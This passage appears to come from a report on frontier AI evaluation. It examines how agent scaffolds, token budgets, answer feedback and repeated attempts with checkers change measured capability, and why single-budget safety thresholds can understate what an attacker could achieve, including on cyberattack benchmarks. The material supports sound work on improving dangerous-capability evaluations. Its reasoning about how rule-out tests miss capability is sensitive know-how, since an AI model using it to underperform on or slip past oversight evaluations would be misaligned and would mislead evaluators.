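*Just a Wrapper?*, by Gundlach, Brown and colleagues at MIT's FutureTech research group, compares scaffolds on cost as well as accuracy. Its data come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records both for 18 models on a range of benchmarks. In the most extreme cases, switching from a general-purpose scaffold to one built for the benchmark gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. The price of a given level of AI performance typically falls about tenfold a year, so that saving equals roughly two years of progress.

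Gundlach and colleagues also found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in price-performance than models did. They first predicted scores from the benchmark and the cost of the run, then added either the AI model or the scaffold as a predictor and checked which improved the predictions more.

This method may understate the importance of models. Expensive models tend to be better, so the cost of a run probably already captures some of the difference between models. Most of the scaffolds also appear on only one benchmark, so it is hard to tell a good scaffold from an easy test. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) describes this as a common weakness of agent leaderboards, where many combinations of model and scaffold are missing. Gundlach and colleagues call their work a first pass and warn that the specialised scaffolds may be overfitted to their benchmarks.

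Exgentic, a study by Bandel and colleagues, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested five general-purpose agent designs with five models on six benchmarks, without adapting any design to a particular benchmark. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) summarises their finding that, for closed models, the choice of model explained more of the variation in performance than the choice of design. Design still considerably affected what a given model could do.

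### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because some measure cost and others measure accuracy. Suppose every tenfold increase in spending adds five points to a model's score. A scaffold that scores ten points higher at the same cost can then reach the original score for a hundredth of the money. A study measuring cost would report a hundredfold saving, which sounds much larger than the ten-point gain that a study measuring accuracy would report.

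*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) cites scores for Opus 4.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, of 57.8% in one scaffold and 52.1% in another. The lower-scoring scaffold fed the model 65 times as much text. A threshold based only on the score would miss most of the difference between the two scaffolds, even though more people can afford a cheaper attack.

The share of score variation that a study attributes to the scaffold also depends on which models it includes, so the share is hard to interpret without knowing the models. In the GAIA table, differences between the five models account for about 89% of the variation among the fifteen scores, and differences between the scaffolds for about 4%. If the table included only Gemini and GPT-5.5, which have similar average scores, the models would account for less than 4% and the scaffolds for almost 80%. A developer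 who asks whether a rival's model matches its own is usually comparing models of similar strength, and the scaffold can most easily determine the answer in such comparisons.

Studies also differ in the kind of scaffold they test. METR, Bandel and colleagues, and Liu and Han used general-purpose scaffolds, while many of those on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard were built for one benchmark. A specialised scaffold contains some of its designer's knowledge of the task, so its score partly reflects that knowledge. These scores are still relevant to safety, because an attacker can also build a scaffold for one job.

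Some of the largest score gaps mainly show that one scaffold was bad. Liu and Han cite a study in which the same scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing one setting moved GPT-4o's score on a test of customer-service tasks by 27 points. This was a difference of only four tasks out of fifteen, and the low score came from the scaffold that scored worst with all three models in the study.

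For a rule-out evaluation, how far an attacker's scaffold could improve on the evaluator's matters more than the gap between the best and worst scaffolds. METR's 2026 test comes closer to measuring this than the GAIA study, because METR started from scaffolds that a careful evaluator already used and looked for better ones. METR found no clear improvement, but it tried only two models and built no specialised scaffolds.

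Gundlach and colleagues recommend measuring a model's maximum ability by running it in several scaffolds and taking the best score. Luck slightly inflates that score. Repeated runs of one setup on SWE-bench Verified have a standard deviation of at least 1.5 points, according to research that Liu and Han cite. If it is 1.5, the best of three equally good scaffolds would score about 1.3 points above their average by chance. In a safety test, this small overestimate errs on the side of caution.

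### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

A respected evaluator's standard scaffold can miss much of what a model can do, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple video games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal for itself. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% in its Standard harness and 99.9% in what it calls the Provider Adapter.

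In the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which shortens a long conversation by summarising the older parts. Astra can then build on its earlier work instead of repeating it.

The run in the Provider Adapter scored higher despite costing less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 in the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with reasoning effort set to none. That was 34 points higher than its score in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

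The 37-point gap may exaggerate the difference in ability. ARC-AGI-3 divides the number of actions a person needed by the number the model took, then squares the result, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. A model that finished every level but took 26% more actions than the human reference would score about 63%. The two percentages therefore don't show how many games Astra failed to finish in the Standard harness.

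OpenAI had already complained about that harness in July. For *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), it turned on retained reasoning and compaction for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives the new score as 38.3%, compared with an official 7.8%. That is nearly a fivefold increase, but OpenAI reported a tripling, so the two scores may not come from the same set of games. The new score put GPT-5.6 Sol ahead of Anthropic's Opus 5, which had officially scored 30.2%.

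François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, considers such settings fair if any customer can use them and nobody developed them for the benchmark. He accepts that different companies' models will then run under different conditions, as long as everyone reports the settings and the cost. He rules out scaffolds that are custom-made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format.

A test described by The Decoder supports that restriction. In it, a hand-made scaffold took Opus 4.6 to 97.1% on a game the scaffold's designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source scaffold, says that Opus 5 scored 99.95% with its software. This vendor-reported figure is weak evidence of general ability unless the games were new to the people who prepared the scaffold.

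Journalists often compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, a mistake that TNW admits it also made. In the Standard harness, Astra still led by 55 points, but the other 37 points of the 92-point gap came from the scaffold.

If ARC-AGI-3 had been an indicator benchmark with an 80% threshold, Astra would have scored well below the threshold in the Standard harness, which ARC Prize uses to compare models fairly.

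### Whether the next model absorbs the gains

Some researchers expect scaffold gains to be temporary, because companies can train the useful behaviour into the next model. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize expects this to happen with the best ideas in scaffold research. Companies have already done this with step-by-step reasoning, which people once had to ask for in the prompt.

A 2024 METR experiment is early evidence for absorption. METR ran several versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, including programming, system administration and research questions. In a basic scaffold, the raw model succeeded on about 5% of them. After OpenAI's post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant, it succeeded on about 30%. METR puts the gain at 26 points, comparable to the gain from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.

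METR then tried to raise the score by improving the prompts and tools and having the model generate eight possible actions at each step. A second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose the best action. Together, these changes added only 8 points, which was not statistically significant. Two publicly available scaffolds did worse than METR's basic one.

METR's result suggests that scaffolding adds little once a company has trained a model well. But METR spent only a day or two prompting the raw model, so it may have overestimated the gain from post-training. It may also have underestimated the gain from scaffolding, since it lacked full access to GPT-4 and didn't try many of the obvious techniques.

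In newer coding results, Opus 5.5 also did about as well with mini-SWE-agent's bare command line as in Claude Code. Epoch AI thinks scaffolds affect weaker models more, citing differences of up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified. That example covers only two models, so the pattern could be a coincidence.

ARC-AGI-3 provides some of the best evidence that a newer model can outscore an older one with a better scaffold and still benefit from that scaffold itself. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, well above the 38.3% that GPT-5.6 Sol reached with OpenAI's preferred settings. Those settings added about 30 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 37 for Astra, so their benefit did not shrink with the newer model.

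Rodionov tested absorption more directly by running GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the same Codex-based agent. With both models, an agent with procedures written for ARC-AGI-3 outperformed the general one, even though the procedures contained no new rules or solutions. One procedure was a small script that restarted a game after a loss. The general agent already had the information it needed to do this, but adding the script closed roughly 34–60% of the gap between the two agents. So GPT-5.6 Sol had not fully absorbed even this simple procedure. The gains also came with higher token use, and Rodionov can't separate the effect of better organisation from that of extra computation.

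Absorption can also tie a model more closely to one scaffold. Gundlach and colleagues point out that Anthropic can train Claude inside Claude Code and adjust both together. They can't show that this already helps, but they expect scaffolds to stay important or become more so. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on records from one scaffold lost as much as 29 points when moved to another. Such a model could score low in an unfamiliar neutral scaffold but perform much better in the developer's own product.

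The two sides may be right about different parts of a scaffold. A model can learn to plan, check its work and recover from errors, so instructions to do these things should become less useful. But training can't let a model read text its scaffold has deleted or use a tool it doesn't have. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) limited a coding agent to a context window of about 20,000 tokens and compared two ways of managing it. Shortening old tool results and responding when the agent got stuck raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72 out of 169. The same changes helped three other models without any adjustment. Newer models with larger windows will fill them less often, but still will on long tasks.

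How quickly later models absorb a scaffold's gains has limited importance for a threshold. Even if the next model does so within months, the current model still performs better in the new scaffold until then. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can also keep improving its scaffold indefinitely.

Absorption may also be slowest for the abilities that worry evaluators most. Companies train their models heavily on the tasks they want customers to use them for, such as programming. METR noted in 2024 that dangerous tasks might be further from what OpenAI had optimised for, which would leave more room for easy improvements. Most of the studies that found small scaffold effects used programming tasks, so their results may be least reliable for dangerous work outside programming, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

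## The same models with much larger token budgets

Some differences between scaffolds come from how much time or text the model gets. Terminal-Bench normally stops a model after a fixed time. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call a fixed budget "an arbitrary operating point". They found that more than half of failed attempts on the benchmark had run out of time. At the standard limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's own scaffold. Most of that gap disappeared when the researchers allowed up to 32 times as long, so Codex had mainly made the model faster.

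A threshold score measured at one token budget may be far below what the same model would reach with a larger one. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AISI measured the difference using budgets of 5 to 100 million tokens. Inference compute is the computation a model uses when it runs, rather than during training.

### How AISI set up the study

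The main experiment tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks: expert-level mathematics (FrontierMath), hard questions from many academic fields (Humanity's Last Exam), command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench), software repairs (SWE-Bench Pro) and medical conversations (HealthBench). The researchers added results that AISI had already collected on 71 capture-the-flag exercises and on The Last Ones, the simulated company network. Ten models had attempted the exercises and five had attempted the network, so the combined results covered twelve models.

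All six models in the main experiment ran in the same simple ReAct scaffold with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens, whereas published tests of Humanity's Last Exam typically allow up to 64,000 tokens. Compaction summarised the older parts of any conversation that passed 130,000 tokens, and the model could submit up to 999 answers per run.

In half of the runs, the model received only a message that its answer had been saved. In the other half, it received feedback after each submission on whether the answer was correct, and the run ended at the first correct answer. Each model made five attempts at each task under each condition. A second model ended any run that produced three or more equivalent answers in a row. The cyber runs followed a similar protocol, but the model always received feedback on success.

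These methods are deliberately simple, and McFadyen and colleagues present their results as a lower bound on what better elicitation could achieve.

### Reading a success curve

A cumulative success curve shows what share of runs have succeeded by the time they have used a given number of tokens. If run *i* first produces a correct answer after *κᵢ* tokens, and there are *N* runs, then

y(t) = (number of runs with κᵢ ≤ t) / N.

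One long run therefore also gives a result for every smaller token budget, provided the model would have worked the same way with fewer tokens.

If the curve is still rising when the budget runs out, the final score is only a lower bound. To measure how fast it is rising, McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the cap with the score at half the cap:

g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀(2).

Suppose a model has solved 40% of tasks at 5 million tokens and 43% at a cap of 10 million. Doubling the tokens added 3 points, and log₁₀(2) is about 0.301, so *g* is 3 / 0.301, or about 10 points per tenfold increase in tokens.

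The logarithm is there because scores tend to rise by a similar amount each time the budget is multiplied by the same factor. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study with Irregular, each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of points, so each further gain of that size took twice as many additional tokens as the one before.

McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as nearly flat if *g* is below 1 point per tenfold increase in token budget. This standard is strict because it allows a gain of only 0.3 points over the second half of the budget. With 71 exercises and five runs of each, a model counts as still improving if it has just two late successes in 355 runs. A model described as "still improving" therefore hasn't reached its limit in the test, but that limit may be only slightly above its measured score.

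Gains can also shrink at larger budgets. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents up to 100 million tokens for each of 14 open-ended problems, where a better solution always exists. All four agents were still improving at the end, but by then more slowly than if they had repeatedly started afresh and kept the best result. Extrapolating from their earlier rate of improvement would therefore have overestimated the gains from later tokens.

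### Where larger budgets helped

The table shows how much the models gained, on average, between the top of the usual budget range and the limit of the study.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Models still improving at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | Mixed |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | One of six without feedback, two with it |
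| Terminal-Bench | 86 | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | All six |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | Mixed |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | None |
| Capture-the-flag exercises | 71 | Not given | 50 million | Not given | All ten |
| The Last Ones | 1 | Not given | 100 million | Not given | Three of five |

The FrontierMath result is uncertain because it is based on only 12 tasks, each worth more than 8 percentage points. The tasks are also public, so they may be in newer models' training data. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam is based on a larger sample of 100 questions, but on both benchmarks some models gained far more than others.

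Terminal-Bench's small gain depends on the starting point. The starting point of 7.3 million tokens corresponds to a limit of 3.3 hours, which the benchmark allows only for its longest tasks. The median limit is 15 minutes. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a companion article from July, starts at 1 million tokens instead and reports that performance on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25% by 10 million. Extra tokens therefore produced large gains on these benchmarks, but evaluators who use the most generous of the usual limits already capture most of those gains.

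The flat results on SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench are harder to explain. On both, more than 90% of the unsuccessful runs ended because the model kept repeating its answer, usually with most of the token budget unused. The model may have been unable to produce a better answer. But a scaffold that pushed it to try a new approach might have made use of the remaining tokens, so a flat curve doesn't prove that the model had reached its limit.

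The cyber results matter most for safety thresholds, and in those tests performance was still rising for every model at 50 million tokens. In AISI's March study, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, no model completed the attack with a budget below 30 million. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found that the early checkpoint of Mythos Preview was still making progress at 100 million. The stronger checkpoint in the June study levelled off before the token limit, at a high average number of steps completed. This may be due more to the test than to the model, since a model that has finished most of an attack has few steps left to gain.

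A fixed token cap cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI took 289 software and cyber tasks and compared the fewest tokens any model had needed to solve each one with the time a skilled person would take. The number of tokens rose roughly in proportion to human time, with a lot of variation. Developers' thresholds often describe long tasks, such as a complete attack on a defended network, so a low cap can hide the ability a threshold describes while barely changing scores on short exercises.

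For the best models, AISI estimates that the time horizon, meaning the length of cyber task they complete 80% of the time, rises from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that horizons doubled every 67 to 91 days at the smaller budget and every 40 to 50 days at the larger one. A developer who used the slower trend to schedule repeat tests for a dangerous capability could easily test too late.

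### Reach, efficiency and reliability

A newer model can have a higher success curve because it solves tasks that older models couldn't, solves the same tasks with fewer tokens, or succeeds more often on tasks already within its ability. McFadyen and colleagues call these reach, efficiency and reliability.

A task counts as within a model's reach if at least two runs solve it, which excludes most lucky successes. Efficiency is the number of output tokens that successful runs use on those tasks. Reliability is the share of runs that succeed on them. The table gives the estimated change from the oldest to the newest model on each benchmark, for a task of average difficulty.

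| Benchmark | Reach: chance that a task is within the model's ability | Efficiency: output tokens per solution | Reliability: success rate on tasks within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag exercises | +49 points | −75% | +22 points |
| FrontierMath | +63 points | No clear change | +61 points |
| Terminal-Bench | +25 points | −33% | +15 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 points | No clear change | +22 points |
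| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 points | −19% | +10 points |
| HealthBench | +10 points | −49% | No clear change |

Reach improved on every benchmark and reliability on all but one, while efficiency improved less consistently. McFadyen and colleagues therefore attribute most of the progress to reach and reliability. But on the cyber exercises, efficiency also improved a great deal. The 75% figure is based on somewhat different sets of tasks, because newer models also solve harder ones. On the 27 exercises that every model could solve, the saving was about 60%.

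Reach determines whether a model can do an attacker's job at all, while reliability and efficiency determine how much each success costs. A single benchmark score mixes the three. A model that always solves the easier half of the tasks and never the rest scores 50%, as does a model that solves every task on half its attempts, but only the second can do the hardest tasks.

AISI also concludes that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones. This was clear on the cyber exercises, FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, where the newer models' curves rose more steeply once the models began to succeed. On the other three benchmarks in the table, the relationship between a model's age and the steepness of its curve was weak or absent. Newer models also did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

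### What extra tokens do for a cheaper model

If a cheap model could make up for lower ability by working longer, restricting an expensive one would achieve little. But a larger token budget can do this only on tasks that the cheap model can solve at least some of the time.

AISI gave GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, 100 million tokens per run on The Last Ones. It reached step 7 of 32 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11, and then stalled. An evaluator who stopped the test at step 11 would have concluded that the two models were equally capable.

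Buchanan and colleagues saw something similar with small open models on Terminal-Bench. Two versions of Qwen 3.5 and Google's Gemma 4 solved many more tasks when they had more time, but their scores levelled off well below those of the stronger models. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a benchmark on laying out analog circuits, the open-weight GLM-5.3 used 34.5 million tokens per task and scored 0.48. GPT-6 Astra used 11.2 million and scored 0.75. Models could check their work as they went, but GLM-5.3 was much worse at using that feedback to improve its designs.

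In other cases, the cheaper model scores higher. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares five low-priced models, given up to four times their normal budget, with Claude Opus 5.5 answering once. On 100 competitive programming problems, GPT-OSS-120B rose from 91% to 97% when its budget was doubled, while Opus scored 93%. At that budget, GPT-OSS-120B cost 5.2 cents per problem, compared with 2.8 cents for Opus, despite its lower price per token. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 99% at its normal budget and cost less than half as much as Opus.

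On 30 terminal tasks, the order was reversed. Opus solved 43%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 10%, and the other four cheap models none. Two of those four also ran with larger allowances and still solved nothing. Neither used its larger allowance, though, so this is not strong evidence that budget can't replace ability. GLM-5 spent about 35 cents per task with the normal budget and only 20 to 22 cents with the larger ones. The extra allowance went towards drafting several plans before carrying out one, which may not have been what these models needed.

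A capable model can also score low because the test is too short. *AutoDataBench* (2026) has one model write tasks that are suitably difficult for another. Kimi K3 scored 0.184 with 45 minutes and 0.541 with 180 minutes. It needed the extra time to try its drafts on the target model and adjust them. A developer who ruled out the capability after testing Kimi K3 only at 45 minutes would have been wrong because the test was too short.

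When a cheap model scores near zero, a developer therefore needs to know whether its score levelled off long before the token cap or was only starting to rise. If it levelled off, the tasks are probably beyond the model in that scaffold, but if it was still rising, the test is only weak evidence that the model would fail with a larger budget.

The same information helps when two models appear to match. Suppose both score 40% at 1 million tokens, but one gains 15 points with each tenfold increase in tokens and the other gains 3. At 100 million tokens they would score 70% and 46%. These figures are invented, but newer models often gain more from extra tokens on cyber tasks, so a cheaper model that matches a newer one at a small budget may fall behind at the budget a serious attacker would use.

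### Is it realistic to tell a model whether it is right?

In half of the runs in the main experiment, and in all the cyber runs, the model received correct feedback on its progress. Someone who uses a model because they don't know the answer can't provide that feedback. If the gains came mainly from it, they would be weak evidence of what the model could do outside a test.

Feedback made little difference to the gains on most of the benchmarks. On FrontierMath, the gain beyond the usual budget was 11.9 points with feedback and 11.4 without. The difference was larger on Humanity's Last Exam, where the gains were 15.5 and 8.3 points. In a separate analysis of repeated submissions, McFadyen and colleagues found that feedback significantly raised the final success rate on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro, but not on the other three benchmarks.

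Even the runs without feedback got some help from the scoring. A run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, even if the model later replaced that answer with a wrong one, whereas a real user would have to pick one. When the researchers counted only the first or the last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse, and did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro. In a small pilot, a second model that chose among the answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks, although such a checker also makes mistakes.

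Whether a model can realistically get feedback depends on the task. A program passes or fails its tests, proof-checking software accepts or rejects a formal proof, and an exploit gives the attacker access or doesn't. Attackers can get this kind of feedback on software they can run themselves, as Mythos Preview did when it used AddressSanitizer to check for memory errors. In *Interaction Scaling* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 solved 73% of 15 hard programming tasks by reasoning alone with a budget of 5,000 tokens, and 93% when it could revise its work in response to feedback. The difference is large, though this was a small test of an old model.

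Results that depend on instant feedback probably carry over poorly to medical advice and laboratory work. A model can't find out within a conversation whether a treatment would work, and someone who follows a flawed laboratory procedure may not learn of the flaw for days.

Live attacks fall in between. The attacker can usually tell whether a step has worked, but a failed step may alert the network's defenders. The Last Ones has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model can try as often as its budget allows. The test is more realistic for an attacker who can practise on a private copy of the target than for one who has to experiment on the target itself.

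### Reporting the whole curve

The first of McFadyen and colleagues' three recommendations is to report performance over a range of budgets and, where possible, to say whether the gains come from reach, reliability or efficiency. Readers can then tell whether a model had stopped improving or the test's budget cut it short. AISI is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets", which are large enough that a model's reach has stopped growing.

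The second is to state all the choices in the protocol and explain why they suit the purpose of the test. If the purpose is to estimate what a particular kind of attacker could do, evaluators should explain why that attacker would have the feedback, attempts and tokens the model received. Published sources often leave out even the basic limits. Of the 61 that McFadyen and colleagues reviewed, 42 gave no token limit, 28 didn't say how many answers a model could submit, and 57 gave no cost limit.

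The third is to compare models at the same token budgets, over a wide range. This matters for thresholds because developers often argue that a new model is no more dangerous than an older one or a rival's, and that argument is weak if the two models were tested with different budgets. It would also reveal cases like GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol, whose ranking depended on the token budget.

A small fixed budget is still a sensible compromise for measuring a trend. AISI keeps a cap of 2.5 million tokens when it tracks time horizons over the years, because without the cap the latest models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. AISI acknowledges that the cap understates what models can do, so the resulting scores are a poor basis for deciding that a model is safe.

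A threshold that uses a single token budget can miss danger at lower or higher budgets. If the budget is small, the test misses what an attacker with a larger one could achieve. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, which could be enough to cross a threshold. An attacker wouldn't need a government's resources for this, since runs with the 50-million-token limit cost AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60. Testing is expensive mainly because evaluators have to repeat many tasks many times, whereas an attacker may need only one success.

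A threshold that uses only a large budget doesn't show how cheaply a model gets its results. A model that reaches 50% with 2 million tokens makes the capability affordable to many more people than one that needs 50 million at the same price per token, but both would score the same at 50 million. Prices also fall quickly, so a budget that only a company can afford this year may be affordable for an individual next year.

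Irregular suggests measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It is usually high at very small budgets, because almost no attempts succeed, then falls, and rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. A model that succeeded in 5% of runs costing $10 each would be far below a 50% threshold, but an attacker would pay only about $200 per success.

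## Many cheap attempts with a checker

An attacker whose model succeeds in one run out of 20 still has to recognise the run that worked. If a checker can do this easily, a weak model can match a strong one by trying until an answer passes. Without a checker, the attacker can't tell which of the 20 answers is right, and more runs won't help.

### The chance of at least one success

Let *p* be the chance that a single attempt succeeds, so that it fails with probability 1 − *p*. Suppose the attempts are independent, meaning that each starts afresh and one failure doesn't make the next more likely. (The repeated submissions in AISI's study were different, because a model could build on its earlier answers.) All *n* attempts then fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one success is

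1 − (1 − p)^n.

In a hypothetical example, a cheap model has *p* = 0.05 and costs $0.10 per attempt, while a strong model has *p* = 0.5 and costs $5 per attempt. In 60 attempts, the cheap model has a 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%, chance of succeeding at least once, for $6. The strong model needs four or five attempts to have about the same chance, which costs $20 to $25, more than three times as much.

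Someone who stops at the first success pays even less. The cost per success is then the price of an attempt divided by *p*, which is $2 for the cheap model and $10 for the strong one. At these prices the cheap model costs less per success as long as its *p* is above 0.01.

The formula also shows that a few failures are weak evidence that a model can't do a task. If a model fails a task ten times in a row, an evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence only that *p* is below 26%. To be equally confident that an attacker with 60 attempts has less than a 5% chance of succeeding, the evaluator would need to see about 3,500 failures in a row. For a single task, that would cost $350 with the cheap model and $17,500 with the strong one.

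### When some tasks are out of reach

A benchmark score gives only the average of *p* over many tasks. Suppose the cheap model has *p* = 0.1 on half the tasks and *p* = 0 on the other half. Its average is still 5%, but the share of tasks it solves in *n* attempts is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.9^*n*), which cannot exceed 50%.

| Attempts per task | Solved if every task has *p* = 0.05 | Solved if half have *p* = 0.1 and half *p* = 0 |
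|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% |
| 20 | 64% | 44% |
| 60 | 95% | 50% |

The two cases have the same score with one attempt per task, and with ten they are only seven points apart. For a given average success rate, uneven difficulty always lowers the score from repeated attempts, because solving an easy task again doesn't raise the score. In 60 attempts the model solves each of the easier tasks about six times, but only the first success counts.

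Anthropic's Firefox test shows why this matters for restricting a model. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 2 of 250 trials, or 0.8%. If it had that same chance on every flaw, about 160 attempts at each would give it the same success rate as a single trial of Mythos Preview. But the two successes came from at most two of the 50 flaws, and the overall rate can't show whether the rest were slightly harder or completely beyond it.

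### When the checker makes mistakes

So far the checker has been perfect and free. Now suppose it accepts every right answer but also accepts a share *f* of the wrong ones. Of all attempts, a share *p* are right and pass, and a share (1 − *p*)*f* are wrong and pass anyway. The chance that an accepted answer is right is therefore

p / (p + (1 − p)f).

With *f* = 0.1, this is about 34% for the cheap model and 91% for the strong one. Sixty attempts by the cheap model produce about three right answers and 57 wrong ones, and the checker accepts about six of the wrong ones. The user gets about nine accepted answers and can't tell which three are right. Doubling the attempts doubles both the right and the wrong answers accepted, so the share that are right stays the same.

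A checker that accepts a fraction *f* of wrong answers multiplies the odds that an accepted answer is right by 1/*f*, whichever model produced it. With *f* = 0.1, the cheap model's odds rise from 1:19 to 10:19, and the strong model's rise from 1:1 to 10:1, or 91% reliability. To make the cheap model's accepted answers equally reliable, the checker could accept only about one in 190 wrong answers.

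When the model can't do a task at all, every answer the checker accepts is wrong. If the checker accepts 10% of wrong answers, the chance that it accepts at least one in 60 attempts is 1 − 0.9^60, or 99.8%. The user nearly always gets a wrong answer, with no sign that the task was too hard for the model.

This is why small models that raised false alarms on repaired code were of limited use for finding flaws, and why AddressSanitizer helped Mythos so much. If a memory-error detector lets through one in every thousand false reports, 98% of the cheap model's accepted reports are real.

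Checks also cost money. If every attempt needs a check that costs *c*, the average cost per success is the price of an attempt plus *c*, all divided by *p*. The cheap model loses its cost advantage once *c* exceeds about 44 cents. If a person charges $5 to check each answer, a success costs $102 with the cheap model and $20 with the strong one. Running a unit test costs almost nothing, but paying an expert to read a page of reasoning almost always costs more than 44 cents.

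### What perfect selection would add

In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) estimated how much real models would gain from perfect selection. They ran 21 models ten times each on every question in 16 benchmarks, mostly programming tests, with some on medicine, reasoning and command-line work. Most of the researchers work at Martian, a company that builds software for choosing between models.

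The first selector is given each model's true chance of answering a question correctly and sends the question to the model with the highest chance. On average, it made 54% fewer errors than the best single model on each benchmark, and it cost about 8 cents per question instead of 17. A version tuned for cost matched the best single model's accuracy for 85% less money.

Luck would inflate these figures if the researchers just picked the model that did best in its ten runs. Suppose all 21 models had a 50% chance of answering some question correctly. The luckiest would get about eight of its ten runs right, so the calculated figure would be about 80%, even though choosing between the models gained nothing. Fowler and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with different numbers of runs. The overestimate shrinks as the number of runs grows, so they fitted a curve to estimate where the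 figure would settle with unlimited runs. They also compared the results with those of a statistical model that estimates each model's true chance from the question's topic and difficulty.

The correction was small on average but lowered one programming score from 53.6% to 49.1%. It is somewhat uncertain because they had only ten runs, and in their simulations the simplest form of the curve needed about 50 to fit well. They used a more flexible curve to compensate.

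Their second selector is more powerful because it picks from the answers of every run of every model and always finds a correct one if there is one. With ten runs of each model, this reduced errors by 82%. The paper's abstract presents that figure as a comparison at matched cost, but its cost table lists an average of $9.34 per question, against $0.17 for the best single model. One run of each model reduced errors by 66% and still cost $0.93 per question. The researchers expect that running the models one at a time and stopping at a correct answer would cost much less.

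Both percentages make the gains look larger than they are on hard tasks, because they average the error reductions from each benchmark, and several benchmarks were almost saturated. One Python test went from 97.4% to 99.5%, which counts as an 80% cut in errors. Across all 16 benchmarks, the first selector raised average accuracy from 82.4% to 88.8%, which removes about 36% of the errors. The smallest percentage reduction in errors was on Terminal-Bench, probably the closest of the 16 to an attacker's work, where the score rose from 40.8% to 49.0%.

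A perfect judge can also supply knowledge that the models lack. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test with four options per question, the second selector scored 100% with one run of each model. But 21 random guesses would include the right option 99.8% of the time, so a judge who always recognizes the right option could score almost as well without the models.

These results are best read as an upper limit for a pool of models. They are weak evidence that cheap models can match an expensive one, because the pool included the expensive ones. But they suggest that testing models one at a time can miss what an attacker could achieve by combining them, at least if the attacker has a near-perfect judge.

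### Systems that had to choose for themselves

ARC-AGI-2 is a good test of choosing among candidate answers without an answer key. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid, with two guesses. A candidate rule is easy to test on the examples, but several rules may fit them all, so a program that reproduces every example can still get the new grid wrong.

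*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that an independent researcher built alone. It generates up to 29 candidate answers with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. In some attempts the models get the puzzle as text, in some they get it as a picture, and in others they write a program to solve it. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then read the reasoning behind all the candidates, and each chooses the two it judges best.

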